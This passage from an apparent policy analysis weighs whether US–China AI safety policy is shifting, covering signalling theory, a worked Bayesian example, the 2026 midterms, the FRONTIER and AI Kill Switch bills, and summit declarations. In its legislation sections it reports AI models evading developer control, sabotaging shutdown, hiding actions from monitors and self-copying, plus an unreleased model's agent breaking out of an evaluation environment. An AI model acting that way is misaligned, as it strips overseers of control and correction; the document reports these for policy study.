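| US elections and legislation | No federal frontier rules under either party | Federal frontier rules become likely only under a president who favours them | Speeches change with elections, legal duties hardly at all | Frontier rules pass with support from both parties, perhaps under Trump |
| Summits and direct talks | China leads in global bodies and the US stays out | The US returns to global bodies after Trump | Many declarations, without deadlines or checks | Both accept commitments that the other can check |
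| Binding Chinese rules | Fairly likely, since they support China's claim to lead | No firm prediction | Binding rules on content and consumer harm, voluntary guidance on frontier risks | Compulsory tests for severe risks |
| Money for safety institutes | Grows in China and stays flat in the US | Recovers in the US after Trump | Little growth on either side | Grows on both sides |
| China near the frontier | Keeps stressing safety after it catches up | No firm prediction | Releases its strongest models with few precautions | Delays or restricts dangerous models |

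Since the swing reading makes few claims about Beijing, Chinese evidence alone can hardly count against it, however much of it accumulates.

### What makes a signal informative

A costly signal is an act that a government without the professed aim would be unlikely to take, because it is expensive or hard to undo. As Yoder explains, a signal can be credible without hurting an honest government, so long as it would hurt a dishonest one.

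Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, distinguished two ways for leaders to send such signals. They can sink costs by paying in advance, for example by mobilizing troops. Or they can tie their hands by making a public commitment that voters or other domestic audiences will punish them for breaking. In Fearon's model, leaders never bluff with either kind of signal, and they do better on average by tying their hands, although that makes war more likely. He acknowledged that real leaders do not always behave as the model predicts.

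CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, has applied the distinction to AI. A government that builds facilities for testing models sinks costs, because it cannot get the money back if it later loses interest. A government that publicly promises to test models ties its hands, provided somebody will punish it for breaking the promise.

That condition is often missing in US–China relations. Yoder cites experiments in which the public punished leaders less for breaking a reassuring promise to a rival than for backing down from a threat, or did not punish them at all. An American president who dropped a joint safety commitment with Beijing might even gain support at home, and Chinese leaders face no competitive national election. Yoder also quotes Fearon's doubt that tying hands works over long periods, since leaders change. For example, Trump cancelled Biden's executive order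 on his first day in office and faced no obvious political penalty.

A measure's cost does not determine how hard it is to undo. A government can spend heavily on a testing centre, and its successor can close it. An American statute may cost little to pass, but repealing it normally takes a vote in both houses of Congress. The Chinese framework and similar guidance are very easy to undo. Siddiqui and colleagues found that a 2024 version of a Chinese standard for generative AI mentioned the use of AI to make chemical or biological weapons, but a later draft omitted this.

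We learn little from even an expensive act if every reading predicts it. For example, China pays for the headquarters and training programmes of its new world AI organization, but it would have reason to do so whether it wanted lasting influence, cared only about appearances, or feared dangerous AI.

Domestic motives are harder to separate from a real concern with catastrophic risk, because both can produce the same act. Yoder calls this issue ambiguity. China's claims in the South China Sea, for instance, might be about natural resources, military power, control of shipping or national identity, and observers can't tell from the claims alone which matters most.

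Compulsory tests of Chinese models would be just as ambiguous. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) notes that developers must already file a model with the CAC and meet its standards before launching it, a requirement that mainly serves political control. Commercial advantage is another possible motive. Wong and Fedasiuk's *China's AI Governance Offensive Threatens U.S. Tech Leadership* (2026) argues that a country that sets technical standards can give its own companies an edge in world markets. American actions are ambiguous too. MacCarthy's *How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle* (2026) says that Washington has set up "a de-facto licensing regime" for American models, but attributes it to the pursuit of technological dominance.

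The details of a testing rule can help show the motive behind it. Tests that cover only public chatbots and forbidden content fit a concern with censorship. Tests of whether a model helps with biological weapons, or of models that a company uses only internally, fit it much less well. Motive matters less for judging whether a policy will last than for judging whether it is sincere. Tests that Beijing wants for domestic reasons may well outlast any that it introduced to impress foreigners.

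### An illustrative example

The following numbers are invented, only to show how much a weak or a strong signal should change someone's mind. Suppose an observer starts by giving each of the four readings a 25% chance of being right. After each new event, the observer estimates how probable that event would be if each reading were true. This is the reading's likelihood. The observer multiplies each reading's current probability by its likelihood, then divides each result by the total so that the four add up to 100% again.

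| | Lasting exchange | Swing tied to one administration | Change in words only | Common turn towards safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| Likelihood of a pro-safety speech by a Chinese leader | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| **After the speech** | 26% | 26% | 23% | 26% |
| Start again | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| Likelihood of binding Chinese pre-release tests | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
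| **After the tests** | 31% | 25% | 6% | 38% |
| Likelihood that Trump then signs a federal frontier law | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| **After the tests and the law** | 10% | 16% | 4% | 71% |

(Some rows add up to 101% because of rounding.)

For the speech, the multiplication gives 0.225 for each of three readings and 0.2 for the words-only reading, a total of 0.875. Dividing 0.225 by 0.875 gives each of those three a probability of 26%. The speech changes the probabilities very little because Chinese leaders would probably give it whichever reading was true.

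For the tests, the four products are 0.125, 0.1, 0.025 and 0.15, which add up to 0.4. The words-only reading falls to 0.025/0.4, or about 6%. The tests barely separate a lasting exchange from a common turn, since they are fairly likely under both readings, but the American law does separate them. Multiplying the probabilities after the tests by the likelihoods for the law gives about 0.031, 0.05, 0.013 and 0.225, and the last is 71% of the total.

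The method can mislead if the observer treats related events as independent. Ten similar speeches, counted separately, would lower the probability of the words-only reading from 25% to about 9%, although the tenth speech adds almost no evidence beyond the first. The law and the tests might also be connected. If Trump signed partly because China had just acted, the law would be more likely under every reading. With likelihoods for the law of 0.3, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.7, the probability of the common turn would end at 55%.

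The likelihoods are also judgments, and people who favour different readings will choose different ones. Someone who thinks Beijing would impose tests mainly for political control might raise the words-only figure from 0.1 to 0.3, and the probability of that reading would then be 17% once tests were imposed. The method also leaves no room for an explanation nobody has thought of, or for two readings that are each partly right, because the percentages always add up to 100.

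### Measurement traps

Counting how often governments mention "safety" is not a reliable way to compare how much they care about it. In *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities*, Guo and Zhang (2026) counted *anquan* 196 times in their Chinese policy texts and "safety" only 26 times in their American ones. Part of the gap arises because *anquan* means both "safety" and "security", and "security" appears another 25 times in the American texts. The Americans also often wrote about the same concerns in other words, using "risk" 152 times and "harm" 72 times.

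Collections of quotations have a similar weakness. In *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance*, Wasil and Durgin (2024) searched for public statements in which experts and officials in both countries acknowledged extreme risks or threats to safety and security. They say that their search was not systematic. Their collection shows that influential people in both countries have expressed such fears, but not how common the fears are.

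The new names of institutions do little to separate the four readings, because all four are compatible with them. China Focus argues that the change from "safety" to "security" is substantive, because "safety" suggests a danger that countries share and "security" suggests an advantage that one of them seeks. That may describe the American government's intentions.

Translation can make the same document appear to be about security or safety. TC260's February 2024 requirements for generative AI are "Security Requirements" in Wasil and Durgin's paper and "Safety Requirements" in Siddiqui and colleagues' paper. The document instructs companies to suspend users who enter "illegal" or "unhealthy" material three times in a row. It also instructs them to treat with caution any model that can deceive humans, copy itself or modify itself. Quoting only one of these instructions could add to the confusion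 by misrepresenting the document as a whole.

Announcements can also be mistaken for enactments. AGORA, a database of AI policy documents, labels China's *AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0* "enacted", although it is voluntary guidance. Anyone who counted enacted documents would give it the same weight as a statute. A better record would give the date each measure took effect, the companies it binds and the penalty for ignoring it.

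### A study of official language

Guo and Zhang did more than count words. They collected official texts from the US, China and the EU for 2023 to 2025, including Biden's order and Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative, and studied which terms appeared close together. Their software moved a window of 15 terms along each text. It then scored every pair of terms by how much more often they shared a window than they would by chance. If P(x) is the share of windows that contain the term x, and P(x,y) the share that contain both x and y, the score is:

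log₂[P(x,y) / (P(x) × P(y))] ÷ −log₂ P(x,y)

A score of 0 means the terms appear together no more often than they would by chance, and 1 means they always appear together.

In the American texts, "safety" was closest to "robustness" (0.38) and "reliability" (0.34). In the Chinese texts, *anquan* was closest to "stability" (0.24), followed by "evaluation" and "rights/interests" (0.23 each). Guo and Zhang conclude that Americans use "safety" to mean that a product works properly, while in China *anquan* amounts to keeping social order. If so, the two governments could sign a joint statement on AI safety and mean different things by the term.

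The evidence for this is weaker than the scores suggest. A 15-term window passes over each occurrence of a word 15 times, and "robustness" and "reliability" appear in only 15 windows each, which implies that each occurs just once in the American texts. The Chinese result is based on more mentions, but "stability" is barely ahead of "evaluation", and "stability" can describe a machine as well as a society. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) also found growing concern about loss of control in the Chinese safety framework, which is hard to reconcile with a definition based only on social order.

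Guo and Zhang also combined three years of texts into one network for each government, so their results cannot show whether either government changed its language after Trump took office. They add that policy texts record what governments intend, which may differ from what officials enforce.

Siddiqui and colleagues used a slower method that better suits the question of the reversal. They read 30 Chinese and 14 American documents in the original languages and classified individual passages by the risk they described. The two sets of documents overlapped moderately on dangerous capabilities. Both mentioned chemical and biological weapons, the American ones more often. The Chinese documents expressed some concern about models that copy themselves or evade human control, but the American documents discussed this much more widely.

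The team collected its documents in April 2024, before the Chinese plenum. Of the 189 American passages, 161 came from the executive branch, many of them from Biden's order. The study therefore describes the two countries before the reversal. Classifying documents from 2025 and 2026 in the same way would show whether each government's list of risks had changed, regardless of wording.

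## Whether US policy changes with elections and Congress

Congress will partly determine whether the American retreat outlasts this administration, because a statute is harder to undo than an executive order. Since 2025, members of both parties have rejected parts of the White House's approach, but they have not passed anything to replace it.

### The White House and the state laws

With no federal rules for frontier AI, debate in Washington turned to whether states could have their own. In the summer of 2025, a large budget bill included a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. On 1 July, senators voted 99 to 1 to remove it, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The majority included almost every senator from Trump's party, which controlled the Senate.

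The Senate's vote against the moratorium on state AI laws is weaker evidence of support for frontier safety than the margin suggests. The moratorium covered more than laws on frontier models, so a senator could oppose it to protect children's safety laws, or because they believed in states' rights generally. Letting states regulate AI is also much easier than agreeing on a federal law. The vote does show that the Senate was unwilling to stop states from regulating AI while Congress itself did nothing.

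The White House then tried to override state AI laws without Congress. On 11 December 2025 Trump signed Executive Order 14365, ordering a Justice Department task force to challenge those laws and barring states with "onerous" ones from some funding from a federal broadband programme. An executive order can put pressure on states, but it cannot displace their laws. On 12 December the office of Ted Lieu, a Democratic representative from California, said that only Congress could do that. On 20 March 2026 the White House sent Congress a legislative framework, asking for a "minimally burdensome national standard".

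The administration's position had shifted a little by the summer. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) mentions an executive order, signed a few days earlier, that set up voluntary federal reviews of new frontier models. On 29 September, Trump and the heads of six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed a voluntary accord at the White House. The Associated Press reported that month that it covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board. The accord does not require companies to report problems to regulators.

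Between January 2025 and September 2026, the administration came to accept government testing and outside audits as good practice, but not that the law should require them. Trump or a later president could drop the reviews and the accord at any time.

### What voters said in November 2026

Democrats won both houses of Congress in the midterm elections of 3 November 2026. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that by 1 December Democrats had won at least 259 House seats to the Republicans' 173, and 56 of the 100 Senate seats. They also took six governorships from Republicans, for a total of 30.

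Lau and colleagues think voters appear to have given Congress a mandate to deal with AI, citing an NBC exit poll in which more than half of voters said AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), a law firm's briefing, reports that 56% of voters in one exit poll called these issues a "crucial or major factor". Two-thirds of voters in the NBC poll also said AI would harm society more than help it, according to an article carried by NDTV Profit, an Indian business news outlet.

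We can't tell from either result how many voters want frontier rules. The first combines AI and data centres, so someone angry about a nearby construction site and someone afraid of losing control of AI would give the same answer. The second is about harm in general, which could mean lost jobs or children talking to chatbots. Voters also had many other reasons to vote against Republicans. TheWrap's *Trump Grilled on Midterm Losses, His Own Mortality in '60 Minutes' Interview* reports that Trump accepted that the war in Iran and rising petrol prices had contributed to the losses.

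The most direct votes were about data centres, which voters rejected in 40 of 41 ballot measures, according to *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). These measures affect where companies can build but do not require anyone to test a model.

Congress could respond to this anger without addressing the risks of frontier AI. On 9 November the Senate voted 73 to 25 to advance a bipartisan bill that would change federal permitting and direct the energy regulator to protect electricity customers from data-centre costs. Neither of the two main House bills on frontier AI had reached the floor by the end of the month. Lawmakers who want something to show worried voters before 2028 can more easily promise lower electricity bills than audits of companies' plans for catastrophic risk.

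Some winning candidates raised both concerns. Crowell & Moring mention William Lawrence, a new representative from Michigan, who campaigned against local data centres and called for a pause in AI development. Abdul El-Sayed, elected to the Senate from the same state, wants to ban superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Senator Jon Ossoff of Georgia, who won re-election easily, attacked technology billionaires in his victory speech for building something they say could cause human extinction. Frontier risk was therefore part of the campaign, though the polls cannot show how large a part.

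### What the campaign money shows

Two networks of super PACs, which can spend unlimited sums on elections, fought over AI. Public First wants stricter regulation and gets part of its money from Anthropic. Leading the Future wants light federal rules that override state laws. Its largest donors include the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, and Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI. NDTV Profit gives these results, with two of Leading the Future's races still undecided at the time:

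| | Public First | Leading the Future |
|---|---|---|
| Spending | More than $63 million | At least $54 million |
| Congressional candidates backed | 17 | 48 |
| Elected | 10 (59%) | 41 (85%) |

Leading the Future appears to have done far better, but a win rate mostly measures how safe a group's candidates were to begin with. To use invented numbers, a group that backs 40 candidates who each have a 95% chance of winning and eight who each have a 25% chance can expect 40 wins out of 48 (38 plus two), even if its money changes nothing. Stan reports that most of the roughly $10 million Leading the Future spent on the general election went to safe seats.

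*Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) describes how groups give small amounts to near-certain winners to gain goodwill and raise their own win rate. In 2024, for example, 32 of the 39 candidates endorsed by one cryptocurrency group already held their seats.

White prefers to look at competitive races. Of the 12 decided by the morning after the election, the side backed by cryptocurrency and AI money lost nine. The groups spent $74.7 million on the losing side and $28.3 million on the winning side. This is a better measure than a win rate, but it is weak evidence about AI because the cryptocurrency industry spent more than $64 million on a single Senate race in Ohio.

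The AI races are also hard to interpret individually. Leading the Future spent more on Darline Graham, the Republican candidate for the Senate in South Carolina, than on any other candidate in a competitive general election. Estimates range from $4.1 million to $4.8 million, and she lost in a heavily Republican state. Her opponent called her "Data Center Darline", so the race may have been more about data centres than frontier models. Public First spent $960,000 in a primary on an Alabama Republican who then lost in a district redrawn to favour his party. Stan cites a finding by *Fortune* that most Republicans backed by either network in the closest races lost. Party probably mattered more that year than a candidate's position on AI.

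The most expensive AI fight was in a Democratic primary in New York in June. Public First spent about $15 million to support Alex Bores, a co-author of the state's frontier AI law, and Leading the Future spent more than $8 million against him. Bores lost, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety, so Public First's defeat did not send an opponent of regulation to Congress.

Campaign spending didn't reliably win candidates' agreement either. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, the governor-elect of Florida, who then backed state AI rules that the group's donors oppose. Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat and one of the group's main beneficiaries, has called for federal guardrails.

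This is stronger evidence about the industry's influence than about voters. If members of Congress feared losing their seats for supporting AI rules, the 2026 results gave them less reason to. That matters to the lasting-exchange reading, which relies partly on pressure from technology companies. But those companies don't need to win elections to stop a bill. Leading the Future still had just over $20 million left, and NDTV Profit notes that access to a few lawmakers can be enough to block or weaken legislation.

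### What the main bills would do

Two bipartisan bills introduced in the House on 23 July 2026 show what a federal return to AI safety might look like. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925). Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917).

The *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, the same figure as the main threshold in Biden's order. Its definition of catastrophic risk requires more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The model must also have contributed in one of a few ways, such as helping to make a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or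 user.

The duties grow with the size of the company. Every frontier developer would have to publish a report with each new model it releases, including any assessments of catastrophic risk, and report serious incidents to the Commerce Department. Developers that have taken in more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the past three years would also have to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk, follow it, and pay for an independent audit every year. These large developers would have to report at least every three months, or on another schedule agreed with the government, on the risks from models they use only internally.

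The strictest duties would apply to companies with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over the same period. They would have to hire a government-licensed inspector to judge both whether they had kept their promises and whether their precautions were adequate. The inspector would report to the company and the government at least twice a year.

The Commerce Secretary could also order a company to stop developing, releasing or using a model that presented an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last up to 45 days. A final order would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it after a new finding. Anyone who wilfully broke an order could go to prison for up to ten years.

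The *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) is much narrower. It would require companies to be able to cut off users, stop a model from running, or shut it down. The Homeland Security Secretary could order them to do so after certain incidents, including a model sabotaging an instruction to shut down, hiding its actions from monitors, or pursuing a goal that its developer and operator did not intend. Unintended behaviour that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage would also qualify.

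| | FRONTIER Act | AI Kill Switch Act |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Over 10^26 operations in training | Computing for development worth over $100 million at US cloud prices |
| Companies covered | All developers of such models, with more duties for larger ones | Companies that offer the model to others and earned at least $500 million from it the year before |
| Deadline for incident reports | 72 hours, or 24 hours to the police or another law enforcement agency if lives are at imminent risk | 15 days |
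| When the government can intervene | When a catastrophic risk is imminent | After an incident |
| Highest civil penalties | $1 million a day for breaking the reporting and audit rules, $10 million a day for defying an emergency order | $2 million a day, or $20 million a day for breaching the emergency provisions |

The press release from Rep. Ted Lieu's office, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), describes the shutdown power as covering systems that "can cause catastrophic harm". The bill itself allows a shutdown order only after a listed incident has happened, but some of those incidents, such as a model hiding its actions, need not have hurt anyone.

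The July break-in at Hugging Face is a useful test of the two bills. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the break-in began during an internal evaluation and involved a model that OpenAI had not released. The Kill Switch Act might not have applied, because it excludes incidents during structured testing and covers only systems that a company offers to others. The testing exclusion arguably ends once an agent leaves the controlled environment, but the model would still have been unreleased. The FRONTIER Act fits the case better because it covers models that a company uses internally and lists loss of control as an incident, with no exception for tests.

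The Kill Switch Act and the FRONTIER Act are not good evidence that the break-in changed minds in Congress, because work on both began before OpenAI disclosed it. Lieu and Moran introduced the Kill Switch Act two days after the disclosure, so it is sometimes attributed to the break-in, but the printed bill has a drafting date of 13 July, more than a week before the disclosure. The FRONTIER Act grew out of a draft published in June. The break-in may still have won the bills support afterwards.

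### How much a law would depend on the president

A hostile administration could weaken even a statute. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Commerce Department would write the detailed rules and license the inspectors. The largest companies would not have to hire an inspector until a year after the department licensed the first one, so the department could keep that requirement from taking effect by never licensing anyone. It could also raise the computing threshold, which would exempt some models, but the bill does not give it the same power to lower the threshold.

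The standard for adequate precautions also leaves room for judgment. Precautions are adequate if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, so officials who expect enormous benefits from AI could accept a great deal of risk.

Other parts of the bill, such as the 72-hour reporting deadline and the annual audits, would apply whatever the president thought of them. State attorneys general could choose to receive the incident reports and sue companies that broke the rules, so enforcement would not depend entirely on the federal government. If Congress passed the bill with these parts intact, a later president would need Congress to remove them.

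### A ceiling or a floor

The hardest dispute over the FRONTIER Act is about its effect on state laws. Section 9 of the bill, as introduced, would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning disclosure of catastrophic risks, outside audits and incident reporting. States could still regulate how people use AI, protect children and apply general laws.

That makes the federal rule a ceiling. If a state required incident reports within 24 hours and the federal limit was 72 hours, companies could ignore the state's deadline. Under a floor, the 24-hour deadline would stand, and the federal rule would override only weaker state laws.

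The June draft had gone further, with a three-year ban on state laws that specifically regulated the development of AI models. A document from Trahan's office said that the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized". Brad Carson, who leads Americans for Responsible Innovation and co-founded Public First, called preemption a "generational mistake". The July bill covers fewer subjects, but Section 9 has no end date.

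Supporters of a ceiling want companies to have one set of rules. Rep. Jay Obernolte's office quoted Scott Peters, a Democratic co-sponsor, praising uniform standards over a different system in each of the 50 states. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, claims that preempting state AI laws would be worth about $600 billion to the federal budget through 2035, mostly in extra tax revenue. The estimate depends on the group's own assumptions about how much faster companies would adopt AI. The argument for uniform rules is also weaker for frontier rules than for AI laws in general, because the companies that train frontier models are among those best able to afford lawyers in several states.

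Opponents include some Republicans. Doug Fiefia, a state representative from Utah, said at a December panel that "three years is a lifetime in AI" (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). He was objecting to the time limit in the June draft, but his point applies even more to a ban with no end date. He would let the federal government handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines and leave matters such as deepfakes and fraud to the states.

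On 19 November Trahan published a summary of a new version that would turn the ceiling into a floor. Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that this version would also require disclosure and audits when companies use AI to build better AI with little human involvement. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan might go ahead without him. She had not released the full text by 29 November.

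The change matters for the reversal because a floor would let states keep raising their standards even if federal enforcement weakened. Without preemption, the bill would be stronger but probably harder to pass while Trump is president, because preemption was the main thing it offered companies and the White House.

### The votes a law would need

Neither bill was close to passing in early December. LegiScan's tracking page, *FRONTIER Act* (2026), shows that the House sent that bill to the Energy and Commerce Committee and the Science, Space and Technology Committee on the day it was introduced. By 18 November, the bill had 11 co-sponsors from both parties. The Kill Switch Act was still in the Homeland Security Committee on 26 November.

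Both bills will lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, unless it passes them first. Lieu hopes to get his through in the weeks before then. His election as chair of the House Democrats, the party's fourth-highest post in the chamber, will give him more influence over the next Congress than over this one. In September, John Kennedy, a Republican senator from Louisiana, planned to ask the Senate to pass a simpler bill by unanimous consent, with a kill switch controlled by companies rather than the government. He told Everett and Gold (2026), in *Congress' AI safety window is closing*, that passing a broader AI bill would certainly be impossible before the midterms and probably also in the weeks after them.

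From January, Democrats will be able to pass bills in the House on their own. In the Senate, most legislation needs 60 votes to overcome a filibuster, so the 56 Democrats would need at least four Republicans. Trump could then veto the bill. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each house, which is 290 representatives and 67 senators if all members vote. Even if every Democrat voted to override, they would still need about 31 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators.

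Some Republicans support frontier AI rules, which suggests that the party is not united in rejecting them. Three of the FRONTIER Act's six original sponsors are Republicans, and Moran also co-chairs a new AI safety caucus in the House with two Democrats. The caucus has more than two dozen members and wants to brief Congress quickly when AI systems fail. But these supporters are far fewer than a veto override would require, and sponsoring a bill that may never reach a vote carries little political risk.

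Democrats could also obstruct each other. Hakeem Jeffries, who is expected to become Speaker of the House, had not ruled out a special committee on AI, but Lau and colleagues cite a Semafor report that some incoming committee leaders were lobbying against it to protect their own authority. That authority is at stake in the two main bills, which went to different committees. One would give new powers to the Commerce Department and the other to Homeland Security. In the Senate, Democrats kept Chuck Schumer as their leader over Chris Van Hollen, who had supported a joint committee on AI. Schumer had not given his view.

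Democrats also disagree on how strict to be. Lieu is drafting a separate bill on testing, audits and disclosure, with a federal floor. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to stop advanced AI development until a new agency exists to protect the public. A Democratic majority could spend much of the next two years choosing between such proposals. At the December panel, Fiefia was not confident that Congress could pass a comprehensive AI law within 12 months, and a privacy advocate did not expect one by then. The head of the computer industry's trade group expected some progress but doubted that a law would be comprehensive.

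Congress is more united on limiting China's access to American chips. Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker, and Hakeem Jeffries, the House Democratic leader, both supported adding chip restrictions to the annual defence bill, which fits the view that both parties support competing with China. Biden pursued both competition with China and rules for frontier AI, so this agreement does not show that one excludes the other.

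### Trump's remarks about guardrails

Five days after the midterms, CBS broadcast an interview in which Trump seemed to soften on AI safeguards. CBS News' *60 Minutes Transcript* (2026) introduces the interview by calling the Republicans' defeat "extraordinary". Asked whether the US should accept the risks of AI to stay ahead of China, Trump said, "I don't mind guardrails". He also said he could work with Democrats on safeguards. *Trump says AI risks can be managed, signals openness to guardrails* (2026) says it was unclear what level of protection he had in mind.

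Associated Press' *Trump dismisses new AI guardrails* (2026) reports that two months earlier Trump had described himself as a sufficient guardrail against rogue AI. On a call to a technology conference that month, he said that robots would not take over and "the whole thing is a hoax", according to Financial Express' *'China has no guardrails'*. The accord followed at the end of September, so he was willing to endorse some precautions even while mocking the fears behind them.

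In his November remarks, he also said he did not want rules that would put the US in "a deep second position" behind China, which he said had no guardrails. The claim about China is wrong as a general statement, because China has rules for public chatbots. But his condition gives him a reason to reject almost any American law. Binding Chinese rules on frontier models would make his argument harder to defend, so the US signal is linked to the Chinese one.

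It is also unclear whether he kept to the softer line, because reports of his 19 November speech in Shenzhen differ. Hürriyet Daily News' *'US opposes globalist regulation of AI'* (2026) reports that he opposed "globalist regulation" of AI, while Hindustan Times' *'AI almost completely good, but won't allow it to be stifled'* reports that he opposed "robust regulation". The first version would leave room for an American law, but the second would leave little.

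The interview is weak evidence of a change because Trump had just lost an election in which AI was unpopular, and he risked nothing by vaguely offering to work with Democrats. His support for a particular bill would be stronger evidence, because Republicans in Congress could then vote for it without defying him.

### What to watch for in Washington

These observations would suggest that the American side of the reversal is lasting:

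- Trump vetoes a frontier bill, and too few Republicans vote to override him.
- Congress passes a law that stops states from regulating frontier models and puts little in place of their rules. This would be the strongest sign, because a later president could not reverse it alone.
- Democrats control Congress and the presidency after 2028 and still don't pass frontier rules.

These would suggest that it is unwinding:

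- A federal law requires developers to report incidents and submit to outside audits on severe risks, and the responsible department writes the rules and enforces them.
- Enough Republicans support such a law to pass it over a veto.
- A president elected in 2028 restores compulsory federal reporting. An executive order would show that policy follows the presidency, while a statute would show that the change might last.

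Several events would show neither, even if they got much attention. Data-centre laws, chip controls, hearings with technology executives and another voluntary accord can all happen without any new duty on frontier developers. If the present Congress ends in January without passing a law, that would also mean little, because it has only a few weeks left.

A change could also begin inside the administration. Trump might make the voluntary reviews compulsory, tell the Justice Department not to challenge state frontier laws, or send Congress a bill with real penalties. Any of these would be evidence against the view that American policy cannot change without a new president. A change after a serious AI incident would support the idea of a common turn towards safety, while one that followed only bad polls would support an electoral explanation, although the two may be difficult to separate after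 2026.

Stephen Miller replaced Susie Wiles as White House chief of staff about an hour after Trump recorded the CBS interview. The change could affect AI policy in either direction, so it is not enough to show a shift. The first real indication would be an order or a bill.

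## What governments signed at summits and in direct talks

A year after refusing to sign the declaration at the global AI summit in Paris, the United States and Britain both endorsed the next summit's declaration, as did China. In September 2026 the United States and China also agreed to hold talks on AI and to set up a channel for warning each other about incidents. These agreements are only weak evidence that the reversal is fading, because most of them require very little of the governments that made them.

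### A declaration that everyone could sign

India hosted the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in the third week of February 2026. India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) lists 92 endorsers of the summit's declaration: 90 countries, the EU, and the International Fund for Agricultural Development, which is a UN agency. Some accounts give lower totals because more governments joined after the summit. News On AIR's *India-AI Impact Summit concludes with adoption of New Delhi Declaration* (2026), for example, gave 88 on 21 February. The final list includes the US, Britain and China, as well as Russia and Ukraine, and Israel and Iran, which suggests that the declaration contained little that any government would object to.

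The declaration does not contain the words "safety", "risk" or "testing". The closest it comes is a paragraph headed "Secure and Trusted AI", in which the signatories recognise "the importance of security in AI systems" and of "industry-led voluntary measures". That paragraph does not mention biological weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control. The declaration is short but uses the word "voluntary" ten times, mostly to describe platforms and guidelines that the signatories "take note of".

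Even the Paris text had noted the commitments made at Bletchley and Seoul, but the New Delhi declaration names none of the earlier summits.

| Summit | US | Britain | China | What the text contains on severe risks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, 2023 | Signed | Signed | Signed | A warning of catastrophic harm from misuse and from problems of control |
| Paris, 2025 | Refused | Refused | Signed | One paragraph that notes earlier commitments |
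| New Delhi, 2026 | Signed | Signed | Signed | Nothing specific, and one paragraph on security |

Two other products of the summit are less relevant than they sound. The Trusted AI Commons is a shared collection of tools, benchmarks and good practices, with a guidance note. It could help a government that already wanted to test a model, but nobody has to use it. Companies also made voluntary promises, called the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments. According to Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’ endorsed at global summit* (2026), the first of these concerns data on how people use AI. Economists might find such data valuable, but a company can share it without looking for dangerous capabilities.

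Fortune (2026) described the week as big on investment and "thinner on binding commitments". It also reported that the declaration came out late on Saturday, though most people had expected it on Friday. The cause of the delay is unclear.

All four readings predict that the three governments would sign a text like the New Delhi one, so their signatures do little to show which reading is right. Comparing it with the Paris text is more useful, because it shows that American and British signatures depend on things other than severe risks. Britain signed the New Delhi text even though it does little to meet British complaints about the Paris one. It is no clearer about global governance and has one vague paragraph on security. The Americans had disliked the inclusive language in Paris, but in New Delhi they accepted an Indian motto about welfare for all, in a text that also promised to respect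 "national sovereignty".

China signed a text with less about safety than the one it had signed in Paris. A government determined to lead on safety might have asked for more, though we don't know whether Chinese negotiators did.

### China's own forum

China launched the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) five months later, on 17 July, at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended, which helped China present the new body as an addition to the UN's work rather than a rival. WAICO has not replaced the global summits either. Russia, Brazil, Indonesia and Kazakhstan joined it after endorsing the New Delhi declaration.

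The passages of Xi's speech that journalists quoted were mostly about access to AI. Hajdari reports that Xi called WAICO "an important milestone in the history of AI development" and urged countries to seize the "historic opportunity" of open-source AI. The Daily Jagran (2026), an Indian newspaper, adds that he warned of "new historical injustices" if some countries were left without the technology, and said that AI should not be "a solo performance by a single country". Later, at a summit of the BRICS group of emerging economies, he proposed an open-source AI community and a shared cloud platform for its members.

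WAICO's membership, headquarters and training places are clear, but its powers are not. Neither account of the launch describes a right to inspect models, a duty on members to report incidents, or a penalty for members that ignore the organisation. Until a published mandate shows otherwise, it is safest to assume that WAICO is a forum for cooperation and training where members may also discuss safety.

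A binding safety duty within WAICO, such as a rule that members must test their most capable models, would be unusually informative because it would apply almost entirely to Chinese companies. The US and Britain are not members of WAICO, and few of the founders besides China have companies near the frontier. China would therefore have imposed the rule on itself in front of the countries it most wants to impress.

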